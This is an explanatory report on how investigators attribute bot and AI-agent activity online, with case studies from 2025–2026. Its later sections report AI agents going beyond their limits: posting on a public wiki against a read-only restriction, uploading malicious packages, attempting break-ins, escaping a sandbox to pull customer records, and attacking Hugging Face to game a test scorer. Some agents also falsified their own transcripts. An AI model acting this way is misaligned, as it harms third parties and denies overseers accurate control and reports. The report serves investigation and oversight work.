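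The budget for model calls is a more promising lead. If the sender was Claude, somebody paid for the calls through an account, and Anthropic or a reseller of its models should have a record of them. The hosting company should also have a record of the customer who rented the server. The sender said it had set up its email address without a domain, a card or a phone number, which would leave fewer records. Schneier also published an email from another self-described agent that had its own domain, so a registrar probably has details of whoever bought the domain.

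### Where the records run out

Getting a company's records by legal order may be slow or impossible if the company is in another country. The public mostly learns what providers decide to publish, so the published cases are a poor guide to how common such operations are.

For a free account, the provider still has an email address, the prompts and some technical data, but no card or bank account to trace. Smith's bulk purchase of email accounts suggests that an address alone may reveal little.

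Operators can also spread their work over several models. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that this was becoming more common. It describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Each provider then has only part of the record.

OpenAI's February 2026 report gives an example of what a provider may miss when operators run models on their own machines. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching hashtags and cartoons online, but they did not appear to have come from its models.

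The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models running locally, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, though OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI had records of the refused plan and the later progress report, but nothing from when the posts were made. If OpenAI had searched its logs only for the text of the posts, it would have found no match, just as if a person had written them. The posts still came from accounts registered with X, YouTube and other platforms, so those companies may hold records that OpenAI does not.

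## Shared servers, domains and claimed identities

A platform such as X can see the email address each user registered with and the IP address behind every visit. If two accounts share either, the same operator may be running both. Investigators also compare hosting companies, web domains and account creation dates. Website owners can fingerprint visitors, using measurable details of their requests that tend to identify the software sending them.

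The rarer a shared detail is, the stronger the evidence that the accounts sharing it have the same operator. Suppose one operator runs 100 accounts and an investigator has identified one of them. If all 100 use an email domain that nobody else uses, a search for the domain finds only the other 99. If they all connect through a mobile network address that 500 unrelated accounts also use, a search for the address finds 599 other accounts, of which only about 17% belong to the operator.

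### The Meliorator bot farm

Email addresses that the FBI obtained from X linked the accounts in a Russian bot farm that US authorities disrupted in July 2024. According to CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*, the operators had registered 968 accounts through two domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* explains that whoever controls a domain can create email accounts on it. Two strangers may both use Gmail, but they would both need the owner's help to get addresses at mlrtr.com.

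The domains' purchase details led investigators to the lead developer, and one of the domains linked the accounts to Meliorator, the bot software that ran them. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, reports that the developers hosted Meliorator on a subdomain of mlrtr.com, which was also tied to the accounts.

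The advisory also lists the servers behind each domain, with dates. From July 5 to December 31, 2023, both domains pointed to the same IP address. On January 9, 2024, mlrtr.com moved to a new address, and three days later otanmail.com appeared there too. Unrelated customers of a hosting company often share a server, but they rarely move to the same new one within three days unless the company is moving them.

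The server addresses would have been a poor basis for blocking anyone. One had been active since January 2011, more than twelve years before otanmail.com used it, so it had probably served other customers. The FBI and its partners recommended vetting the addresses before acting on them. They also noted that two service providers on their lists were legitimate businesses.

X would have had trouble linking the accounts by their connections, because Meliorator made each persona appear to connect from its supposed location. However, the software gave every bot the same user-agent string, which could have helped X find the accounts if few ordinary users shared it. X had suspended many of the accounts before the government acted. This lends some independent support to the FBI's list, though the U.S. Department of Justice does not explain how X found them.

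The infrastructure led investigators to a developer, but they needed other evidence to establish who else was involved. The affidavits describe an editor at the state broadcaster RT who organised the software's development, and an officer of Russia's security service, the FSB, who led a group with access to it. CyberScoop reports that the FBI used information from an unnamed US agency in its account of the project's origins at RT. The affidavits supported search and seizure warrants, which require less proof than a conviction.

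These links don't show how much the accounts did on their own. Operators could assign the accounts automated scenarios, such as liking or reposting. The software used AI to create profiles and could also write messages to suit a persona.

### The "Tech and Tariffs" network

A model company investigating posts on someone else's platform normally can't see registration emails or IP addresses, so it has to look for links in public information. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) starts with a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users generated comments and cartoons criticising US technology policy. OpenAI found this material on X, posted by accounts that appeared to be fake.

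OpenAI had separately noticed another group of X accounts, which began claiming in late 2025 that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. The claims were false. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company could not match their posts to its logs. It connected the two groups through their behaviour instead:

- Accounts making the false claims reposted something that one of the banned ChatGPT users had generated.
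- Accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet, by an unrelated verified user, within a few hours of each other.
- The accounts quoting that tweet had all opened in late 2025, with few or no followers and only a few posts.

A recent opening date and a lack of followers are weak evidence because genuine new users have them too. Quoting the same tweet could also be a coincidence if the tweet was popular. OpenAI therefore checked every account that had quoted it, and all of them appeared inauthentic. This makes coincidence much less likely, but OpenAI may have judged them inauthentic partly by the same opening dates and follower counts. X appears to have suspended all of them independently. OpenAI was also the target of the false claims, so it had a stake in the findings.

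One X account had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. Anyone can copy an image from a public post, and OpenAI considered the shared images insufficient to establish a link to that operation.

A shared ChatGPT account can also link separate channels. In the Russian campaign promoting the International Burke Institute, one user generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States and other countries. The user also repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity, and some of the channels shared the institute's posts. These details are stronger evidence of a connection than the logos alone, which a freelance designer might make for unrelated clients. OpenAI treated the channels as part of the operation, which it had first noticed through social media posts.

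### Many people behind one address

IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, has only 4.3 billion of them, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. Customers usually don't know this, according to Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users*. Sharing is especially common on mobile networks and in much of Africa and Asia, where providers have fewer addresses for each user. Office networks and VPNs, which send a user's traffic through another server, also put many people behind one address.

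Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, trained a classifier to recognise addresses that internet providers share among customers. They then compared how websites treated shared addresses and other addresses. A median of 4.8% of requests from shared addresses looked automated, compared with 4.7% from other addresses, but websites using Cloudflare limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often. The bot figures are estimates from Cloudflare's own scoring system, but they suggest that websites were penalising people for traffic from others who shared their address.

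The averages differed more than the medians, at 7% for shared addresses and 13.1% for unshared ones. Some unshared addresses carried only bot traffic, while most shared addresses carried a mixture that came mainly from people. A bad reputation is therefore more informative when an address has only one user.

Cloud hosting can also put many unrelated websites on one server, so the three fox8 sites' shared IP address would have been weak evidence of a connection without their close registration dates and the accounts that linked to them.

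VPNs also make location hard to judge. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, and the operators in both of its cases used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI had to infer their origins partly from their language and subject matter. A platform's location data has similar limits if it depends on the user's connection. X's data helped in the apparent revival of Green Cicada by linking eight accounts to China when their profiles listed other countries. But a location that matches a profile is only weak evidence that the profile is honest, since the operator could be using a VPN. Genuine users can also appear to be in a different country from the one on their profile if they travel or use a VPN.

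A visitor on a home internet connection may be an agent rather than a person. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, tested four agent products by sending them to a page that recorded their features. One, Skyvern, runs in the cloud but arrived through US home and internet-provider connections, including AT&T addresses. An investigator who traced such an address might find a subscriber with no link to the agent or its operator.

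Another product in the test, Perplexity's Comet browser, runs on the user's own computer. The user can browse normally and then ask an AI assistant to take over in the middle of a visit. The IP address, browser and logged-in accounts are the user's in both cases, so they may identify the right person without showing whether that person or the agent clicked a button.

### One scanner, 824 addresses

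A single operator can also appear to be hundreds of unrelated visitors. *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* (2026), by GreyNoise, a security company that monitors scanning, describes automated scanners looking for passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets that website owners had left exposed. GreyNoise recorded requests under six AI crawler names from July 28 to August 23. The requests came from 824 IP addresses in 795 blocks of 256 addresses each, so a website could not stop them by blocking one network.

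Requests under all six names also came from the same 824 addresses and had the same fingerprint. The number of requests under each name was within 0.2% of the others, according to the caption of a GreyNoise chart reproduced in *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (Markovic, 2026). Six unrelated operators would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

The fingerprint alone would be weaker evidence, because it identifies the software, not the machine or its owner. Over 90 days, requests with this fingerprint used more than 1,500 different user-agent strings, most of them for ordinary browsers. Some of those requests may have come from other people using the same program. GreyNoise recommends using the fingerprint to investigate traffic rather than to block it. It did not name anyone behind the scans.

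### Posing as an AI company's bot

The names belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, but none of the 824 addresses was in the ranges that those companies publish for their crawlers. The scanners also never requested robots.txt, the file in which a site states its rules for crawlers, under any of the six names. Anthropic's real crawler requested that file more than any other, in 12% of its traffic, and never looked for credentials.

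GreyNoise counted 263,849 sessions that used "Google-Extended" as their user-agent string. The name had to be false, because no Google crawler identifies itself that way. Publishers put the term in robots.txt to opt out of AI training. But the scanners' string for Anthropic's ClaudeBot matched the real one exactly, so nobody could have spotted the forgery from the text alone.

Other companies reported similar forgeries. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a scanner that used the names of 32 AI bots, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers, to search for credentials, private keys and cloud configuration files. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* attributes the 32 names to a single actor and reports that this actor reached 48% of affected organisations. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts more than 6 million requests for private files that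 were falsely labelled as coming from AI crawlers. The companies may have seen some of the same scans, so adding their figures together could count some activity twice.

Cequence and Fastly sell products that block unwanted bots, and GreyNoise gives paying customers a fuller set of indicators, so all three benefit from concern about impersonation. GreyNoise's finding is the easiest for outsiders to test, because the company published all 824 addresses and the official lists it compared them with. Website owners can look for the same addresses in their own logs.

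Attackers use the names of AI agents that act for users. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and produced errors. Cequence identified the traffic as credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk.

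There were about one and a half times as many of these visits as genuine agent visits in all five industries that Cequence counted that week. Anyone who combined the two groups and trusted the names would have misidentified about 60% of the visits. Impersonation can therefore distort both estimates of how common agents are and judgements about individual visitors.

The sign-in failures are good evidence of what the visitors were trying to do, but they don't show whether a language model controlled them, because a simple script can also try stolen passwords. Cequence advises websites to judge visitors by their behaviour rather than their names, which is also the approach its products take. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, it found that 85% involved reading pages or comparing products, so a visitor that only tries to sign in would be unusual for an agent.

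### Agents that look like browsers

Agents can also pass for people. In September 2026, a large telecom carrier began receiving a new stream of automated traffic the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent. The traffic was labeled as coming from an ordinary desktop browser. Over three weeks, it grew from roughly 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed extra security checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts.

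A browser update distinguished this traffic from that of the carrier's human customers, who took about two weeks to adopt the new version. The share of this traffic using the new version rose from almost nothing to about 98% in 48 hours. Pogorelec attributes the jump to one operator updating a fleet of cloud browsers. A large employer can also update thousands of computers at once, but its staff probably wouldn't start managing their phone accounts in such numbers the day after an agent's launch.

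The update suggests that the browsers had a common manager, but it doesn't show that the same person was using them all. People had presumably asked the agent to handle their own phone accounts, and Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious. The traffic carried no label identifying its source, so the connection to the newly launched agent also depends on timing.

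### Confirming an honest agent

A website can check a claimed identity by comparing the visitor's IP address with the list that the named company publishes. The name is easy to forge, but the address is harder because the website sends the page there, so someone faking an Anthropic address would not receive it. During the weeks when the impostors were active, thousands of visits under ClaudeBot's name did come from Anthropic's published addresses.

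The check must use the address list that matches the claimed name. OpenAI, for example, has separate lists for its training crawler, its search crawler and the visits that ChatGPT makes for users. The lists also change, and an out-of-date one can make a genuine crawler look like an impostor. Castle found that Anthropic offered no fixed address ranges for ClaudeBot, but GreyNoise checked against a published range in August 2026.

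Signed requests let a website identify the company behind an agent without relying on IP addresses. The method, called Web Bot Auth, builds on a standard for signing web messages, and Cloudflare has promoted its use for bots. The company creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. For each request, the agent's software uses the secret key to calculate a signature from details that include the website's name, the page and the company's web address. The website uses the published key to check that the signature matches the request.

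An impostor can copy the company's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Copying a signature from another request doesn't help much, because the signature only works for that request's site and page and has an expiry time.

Castle found such signatures on requests from OpenAI's agent, and they identified ChatGPT as the source. The agent's user-agent string was that of Chrome on a Mac, so a website could not have distinguished it from a person's browser by the string alone. The other three products Castle tested did not sign their requests. Castle could easily recognise Browserbase, a cloud service for automated browsers, as automation, but found nothing that tied the visit to Browserbase in particular.

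A valid signature confirms which company's system sent a request, but not which customer gave the agent its task or what that customer wants. As Castle points out, somebody could use an authenticated agent to make a legitimate purchase or guess passwords.

A missing signature is much less informative, because people's browsers don't sign requests and neither do many agents. If one visitor in 300 is an agent, as in Packer's estimate, and a quarter of agents sign, then about one unsigned visitor in 400 is still an agent. A missing signature would matter more if the visitor claimed to be an agent whose company signed every request, because the visitor would then probably be an impostor.

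## Investigations of runaway agents on public websites in 2026

Agents can also reach websites that their operators never meant them to use. In 2026, agents that AI companies were training or testing posted on public wikis, uploaded malicious software and tried to break into government databases. Outside researchers identified many of them from public records alone, and in a few cases the operator later confirmed running them.

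### Messages on a dormant wiki

The largest find was on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. Roughly 17,000 were on DseWiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and the rest were on sites such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia.

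The agents were looking up public statistics under time limits. A task usually had five questions, with plenty of time for the first and sometimes only about a minute for each of the others. Agents that had already received a question posted the answer for agents that would get the same question later. OpenAI apparently intended the agents to read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way around that restriction.

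The researchers found the wiki in late August while searching for unauthorised agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*. They had asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of site an agent might be able to write to, and then looked at the likely candidates (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). A search like this can find agents only on sites that somebody thinks to check and that have kept what the agents wrote. DseWiki keeps every edit of more than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild most of the deleted pages. It also publishes its visitors' IP addresses, which most websites keep private.

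News reports differ on how long the agents' activity lasted. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives roughly two months, while *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) gives six weeks. In the researchers' timeline, agents first tried to edit a different wiki on May 11 and first successfully edited DseWiki on May 24. Activity jumped on June 16 and stopped abruptly on June 22, after edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. The only later edits were on July 1 and 2. Six weeks is about right for DseWiki, but nearly all the activity fell within the first month.

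Ars Technica also describes the work as a probable test of hacking ability. The tasks Von Arx and colleagues reconstructed were ordinary web research, but the researchers could not tell whether OpenAI was using them for training or testing.

### What each clue shows on its own

Willison counts about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, or one every 47 seconds around the clock. That pace suggests software, but a simple script could match it. The content of the posts is better evidence of language models. On June 19, for example, one agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page that would last longer. A prewritten script would be unlikely to do that.

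The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names. According to Nolan, about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This made OpenAI the obvious suspect, but such names are as easy to forge as the crawler names in GreyNoise's study. A hoaxer would have had less to gain on DseWiki, though, because the wiki had hardly any readers. The agents could also have been a competitor's, since another company's model might call itself an OpenAI product if its training data included text from ChatGPT.

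About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the accounts were very unlikely to belong to thousands of people editing from home. But Azure has too many customers for the IP addresses alone to link the edits to OpenAI.

On June 21, the wiki began receiving visits from addresses associated with OpenAI. The visits could have come from ChatGPT rather than the company's staff, because ChatGPT opens web pages for its users, according to OpenAI's notes on its crawlers. But SiliconANGLE reports that the addresses were on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco and that the visitors browsed the way a person would, which makes this explanation less likely.

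The agents stopped the day after the first of these visits. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had found the message board and had probably intervened. The timing could be a coincidence, because any batch of tests ends eventually. If the batch was equally likely to end on any of the 30 days, there was about a one in ten chance that it would end on the day of the visit or in the next two days. A deliberate shutdown would make such close timing very likely, so the timing multiplies the odds of a shutdown by about ten at most. The agents' brief return in July weakens the case a little, because a company that had found the problem might be expected to prevent a repeat.

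One prankster with an Azure account could produce both the names and the Azure addresses, so they are not independent evidence. The visits are much harder to explain as a prank. Somebody at OpenAI seems to have been looking at an almost unread wiki eleven weeks before the researchers published anything about it. The wiki received visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses on June 26, which looks more like colleagues examining a problem than one employee following a stray link.

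### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI initially said it had not seen the report before publication and could not respond meaningfully, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). It later confirmed the agents were its own. On September 5 it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident".

OpenAI's confirmation is good ground truth for who ran the agents, because the company had the internal records and no obvious reason to take the blame for another company's agents. But it confirmed only that. OpenAI did not say publicly when it had learned of the wiki or whether it had shut the agents down. It also did not confirm that every post in the collection was from an agent. The researchers selected the edits using their own judgment.

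In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues from the visits and other evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki before its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. Reuters' unnamed sources said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the researchers published their report, which could have been before or after the attack. The visits are good evidence that someone on OpenAI's network had opened the pages by June 21, but not of what that person understood or who else heard about it.

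### Malicious packages on RubyGems

A confirmed case can help identify others. A week after the wiki report, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) examined hundreds of malicious packages that had appeared on May 11 on RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) puts the total for May at more than 2,000. RubyGems had noticed the attack at the time and paused new sign-ups.

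Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, identifies three clues. Many of the packages had "oai" in their name, author field or contact address. The code looked as if a language model had written it. The third clue, which Willison finds the most convincing, is that the packages fetched the same kinds of file as the wiki agents had, using similar techniques.

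The other two pieces of evidence are weak by themselves. Anyone could have typed the three letters, and by 2026 any attacker could have used a language model to write code. The resemblance to the wiki agents would be hard to fake, because the packages were uploaded in May and the wiki agents' habits did not become widely known until September. The resemblance could still be misleading if agents from different companies tend to get around the same obstacle in the same way.

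One package contained a comment describing it as a malicious crawler for documents about Southwark, a London borough. Many of the packages collected public data from British government websites, so the agents were probably doing research tasks like those on DseWiki.

The report's title presents OpenAI's responsibility as fact, but in the text the researchers write that they "believe" internal OpenAI agents made the packages. They had spoken to RubyGems, but their analysis used only the public packages. They could not establish whether the agents had managed to steal any users' access keys. According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that its agents were responsible.

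### Scans on urlquery.net

In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported traces of agents in another public archive. The security service urlquery.net scans web addresses that people submit and publishes many of the results. Agents had used it to get around limits on their internet access, so the archive contained their requests. The researchers, from the nonprofit lab Transluce and other organisations, published about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents.

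The scans included three attempts to break into sources of public data:

- The University of New Mexico's digital library, on May 25 and 26.
- Data USA, a site for American statistics, on May 28.
- The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, on June 20 and 21.

All three break-in attempts were minor, and none appears to have succeeded. The agents were looking for ordinary statistics and tried to break in only after normal requests failed.

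Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian agency to the DseWiki agents because of their shared targets, tactics and timing. DseWiki had pages devoted to particular Data USA questions, and the scans covered many of the other sources that the wiki agents wanted. Overlap across so many sources is much less likely to be a coincidence than a shared interest in Data USA alone, since anyone looking for American wage figures might go there.

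From mid-April, thousands of the scans used the same distinctive technique, and the number of these scans collapsed on the same day as activity on DseWiki. A moderator's deletions might have driven agents away from the wiki, but they would not have affected an unrelated scanning service. Activity on both sites must have dropped for a common reason, such as a shutdown at OpenAI or the scheduled end of a set of tasks. This supports the earlier inference that the agents stopped because of something that happened at OpenAI.

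The researchers did not make the same link for the University of New Mexico, although the attempt there came one day after the first edit to DseWiki. They evidently did not consider close timing enough to establish a link.

The investigation's timeline separates "higher confidence" from "moderate confidence" evidence, and the text describes earlier activity more cautiously. The first clear case is from March 6, when an agent sought Thai statistics on drug enforcement. It requested the data directly, then tried two more elaborate approaches, each after the previous one had failed. Such escalation is better evidence of an agent than many identical requests, which a script could send.

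The evidence from November 2025 is weaker because it lacks those details. The scans show bursts of attempts to find old theme-park statistics and Thai government data at different addresses. These attempts resemble the later activity mainly in the sources they targeted, and a person guessing at addresses or running a simple script might have left a similar record. The researchers were less confident that these were the same agents. They also suggested that the agents might have learned to get around restrictions over several rounds of training. The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it.

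On the day the study came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues thought the infiltration probably overlapped with the incident they had found. If so, they had identified the right operator but missed part of what its agents did, because the public scans showed only failed attempts. The researchers had warned that agents might have succeeded through private scans or by other means.

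### Where Transluce held back

Transluce was more cautious about its next findings. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on June 17, including a basic hacking attempt. The researchers also found nearly 900 requests to Library and Archives Canada, where the agents were searching for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of those requests carried attacks.

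June 17 was the second day of DseWiki's busiest week, and the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce said it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". Attribution is difficult partly because a shared target is good evidence only if few operators would be interested in it. The school statistics appeared to match a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's set of research questions for testing AI agents, so other developers could have been testing their own agents on the same question.

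Agents also tried to register as "OpenAI Research" for access to data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, using a disposable email address. OpenAI is the supposed operator, but another operator could have used its name, as with the account names on DseWiki.

Background traffic makes small incidents harder to attribute. Canada's signals intelligence agency pointed out that public government websites "routinely receive automated and potentially malicious requests". Thirteen hostile requests would therefore be weak evidence of an AI agent without the hundreds of requests for old divorce records that accompanied them.

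OpenAI had disclosed on September 25 that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and with Census Bureau data. It said it had found no evidence of a compromise. When the Education Department and Canadian findings came out, OpenAI said it was reviewing them.

### Smaller finds and site owners' own searches

The wiki report gave volunteers a pattern to search for. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits on a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites from agents working on a question about cancer in Iowa. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff also found that agents had used exposed access keys to collect figures from the FBI's public crime-statistics site.

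Some of that evidence came from Vanderbilt University, which has no connection to crime statistics. Its public page of website statistics showed agents requesting one campus news address tens of thousands of times. The log contained the agents' FBI queries, including somebody's access key. Such entries are more useful than a count of visits because they show what the agents were trying to do elsewhere.

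Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that one group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most finds were a handful of posts, nobody had independently confirmed much of the activity, and most of the new sites had no known link to a company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

Investigators have little to compare when a site has only a handful of posts. DseWiki had thousands of posts, a month of dates and a visitor log, but a small site might have only an odd username and a few links, which spam bots also leave. Imitation also became easier after September 4, when anyone could read the original messages and copy their style, so posts reliably dated before then are better evidence.

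Site owners can search records that the public can't see. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced the results of its own investigation on October 5. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits, almost all of them apparently tests on pages that general readers would not see. The foundation also found failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. A website's host can't inspect a visitor's own systems, and the foundation said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents.

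### The WorkOS breach

WorkOS, which provides login systems for other software companies, needed help to explain an intrusion even though it had its own logs. On October 30 it noticed an unusually large number of queries to its customer database and traced them to an internal sales tool. An intruder had been using the tool since October 25, but nobody noticed until the intruder retrieved records in bulk.

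WorkOS announced the breach on November 2. Its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), included observations on AI-assisted attacks. On November 4, Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, placed it among a series of intrusions by hackers using AI. The same day, Antipov (2026), in *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера*, identified the tool as ARTEX, which uses AI agents to test computer systems for weaknesses.

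Identifying the tool as ARTEX could have led investigators to the wrong people. CrowdStrike, a security company, had reported that a China-linked group was using ARTEX against about 200 organisations, so anyone who knew this might reasonably have suspected that group or another criminal.

After the announcement, a security researcher contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility for the breach. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes it to the researcher's AI agent, which had escaped its testing environment. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) says the researcher had been running cybersecurity tests with ARTEX and gave the company timestamps, details of the requests and other records. WorkOS and an independent forensics firm compared these with the company's logs and found they matched.

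The details of the requests were not public, so a false confession would have been difficult to sustain, and the match is strong evidence of who ran the agent. It is much weaker evidence of that person's intent, since an attacker who regretted the break-in would have the same timestamps. The claim that the agent escaped by accident comes from the researcher. Neither side has publicly explained how it happened, and WorkOS's update doesn't identify the agent's language model.

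### Reading the agents' own records

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much better evidence. In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

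With these records they could estimate how many agents took part. About 1,200 used an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On DseWiki, the researchers could count only names. The 3,700 names could belong to more or fewer agents, because one agent may use several names and several agents may share one.

The transcripts also helped explain the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. An outsider who saw only the intrusion might well have assumed they were trying to steal the answers.

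Others examined the same attack from the outside. Steptoe's *The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from its own logs. HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub* describes a study of more than 500 files and other artifacts that agents had left in public repositories. Investigators can learn a great deal from these sources about how an intrusion worked, but a victim's logs don't normally include the attacker's reasoning.

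METR had inside access to OpenAI, but there was so much material that its team relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and it described those agents as often unreliable. Some of OpenAI's agents had also learned to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that the company had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

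OpenAI also decided which dates the team could investigate, starting on June 26, four days after the agents on DseWiki stopped. METR and OpenAI both published their reports on August 26, and neither report explicitly mentioned the wiki. Researchers with no access to OpenAI's records revealed the agents' activity there nine days later. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. METR acknowledged that concern about discouraging future investigations had influenced its editing, but stood by its conclusions.

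### Signals inside a test environment

Some warning signs are visible only to whoever runs the test. According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, the UK AI Security Institute became suspicious of agents running Anthropic's Mythos model when it saw Tor traffic leaving its test environment. Tor is a network that conceals where a connection comes from, and the agents had no obvious need for it because they already had permission to use the internet. A website receiving the same traffic could have recognised that it came through Tor, but not that it came from the institute.

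The agents had also used false accounts to try to persuade a software developer that malicious code was harmless. The developer could see the accounts and the arguments, but without the institute's records would have had trouble telling the agents from a person with several false accounts.

An entry dated July 30 in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* describes a cybersecurity test by Anthropic and the company Irregular in which an internal Claude model failed to reach its fictional target and reportedly scanned about 9,000 real ones. The model broke into a real company's application, then stopped after identifying the system as real. The victim's logs might have shown an intrusion that ended early, but probably not whether the agent had detected its mistake, finished its task or run out of time.

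Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was searching 50 petabytes of data for unintended agent activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, when it notified the owner of a sixth Australian government website.

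## Posting rhythm as a sign of autonomy

People sleep, eat and get distracted, so they post at uneven times, while a program on a timer keeps posting on schedule. By 2011, researchers were using only the timestamps of tweets to look for automated Twitter accounts. If an account's posts nearly always appear exactly on the hour, for example, it probably uses a scheduler.

The time of day when accounts post also helps distinguish bots from people. Discover Magazine's *statistics catch twitter bots in the act* quotes a study in which personal accounts grew busier through the day and peaked at 9pm. Professionally managed accounts tweeted mostly between 9am and 6pm, with a dip around lunchtime, while bots peaked at all sorts of hours.

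Later methods compared accounts with each other. Two strangers may tweet within the same few seconds once, but they are very unlikely to do it twenty times in a row. If each match had a one in four chance, that would happen about once in a trillion tries. Accounts that keep posting at the same times for that long probably share a controller or a trigger, although two businesses that schedule every post on the hour will also match.

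These tests are designed to detect automation. Every account on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, was meant to be automated, so the harder question was whether a person was telling an agent when to post.

### Measuring regularity

The usual measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.63:

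0.63 ÷ 4 = 0.16

Another account leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. The mean is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6:

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

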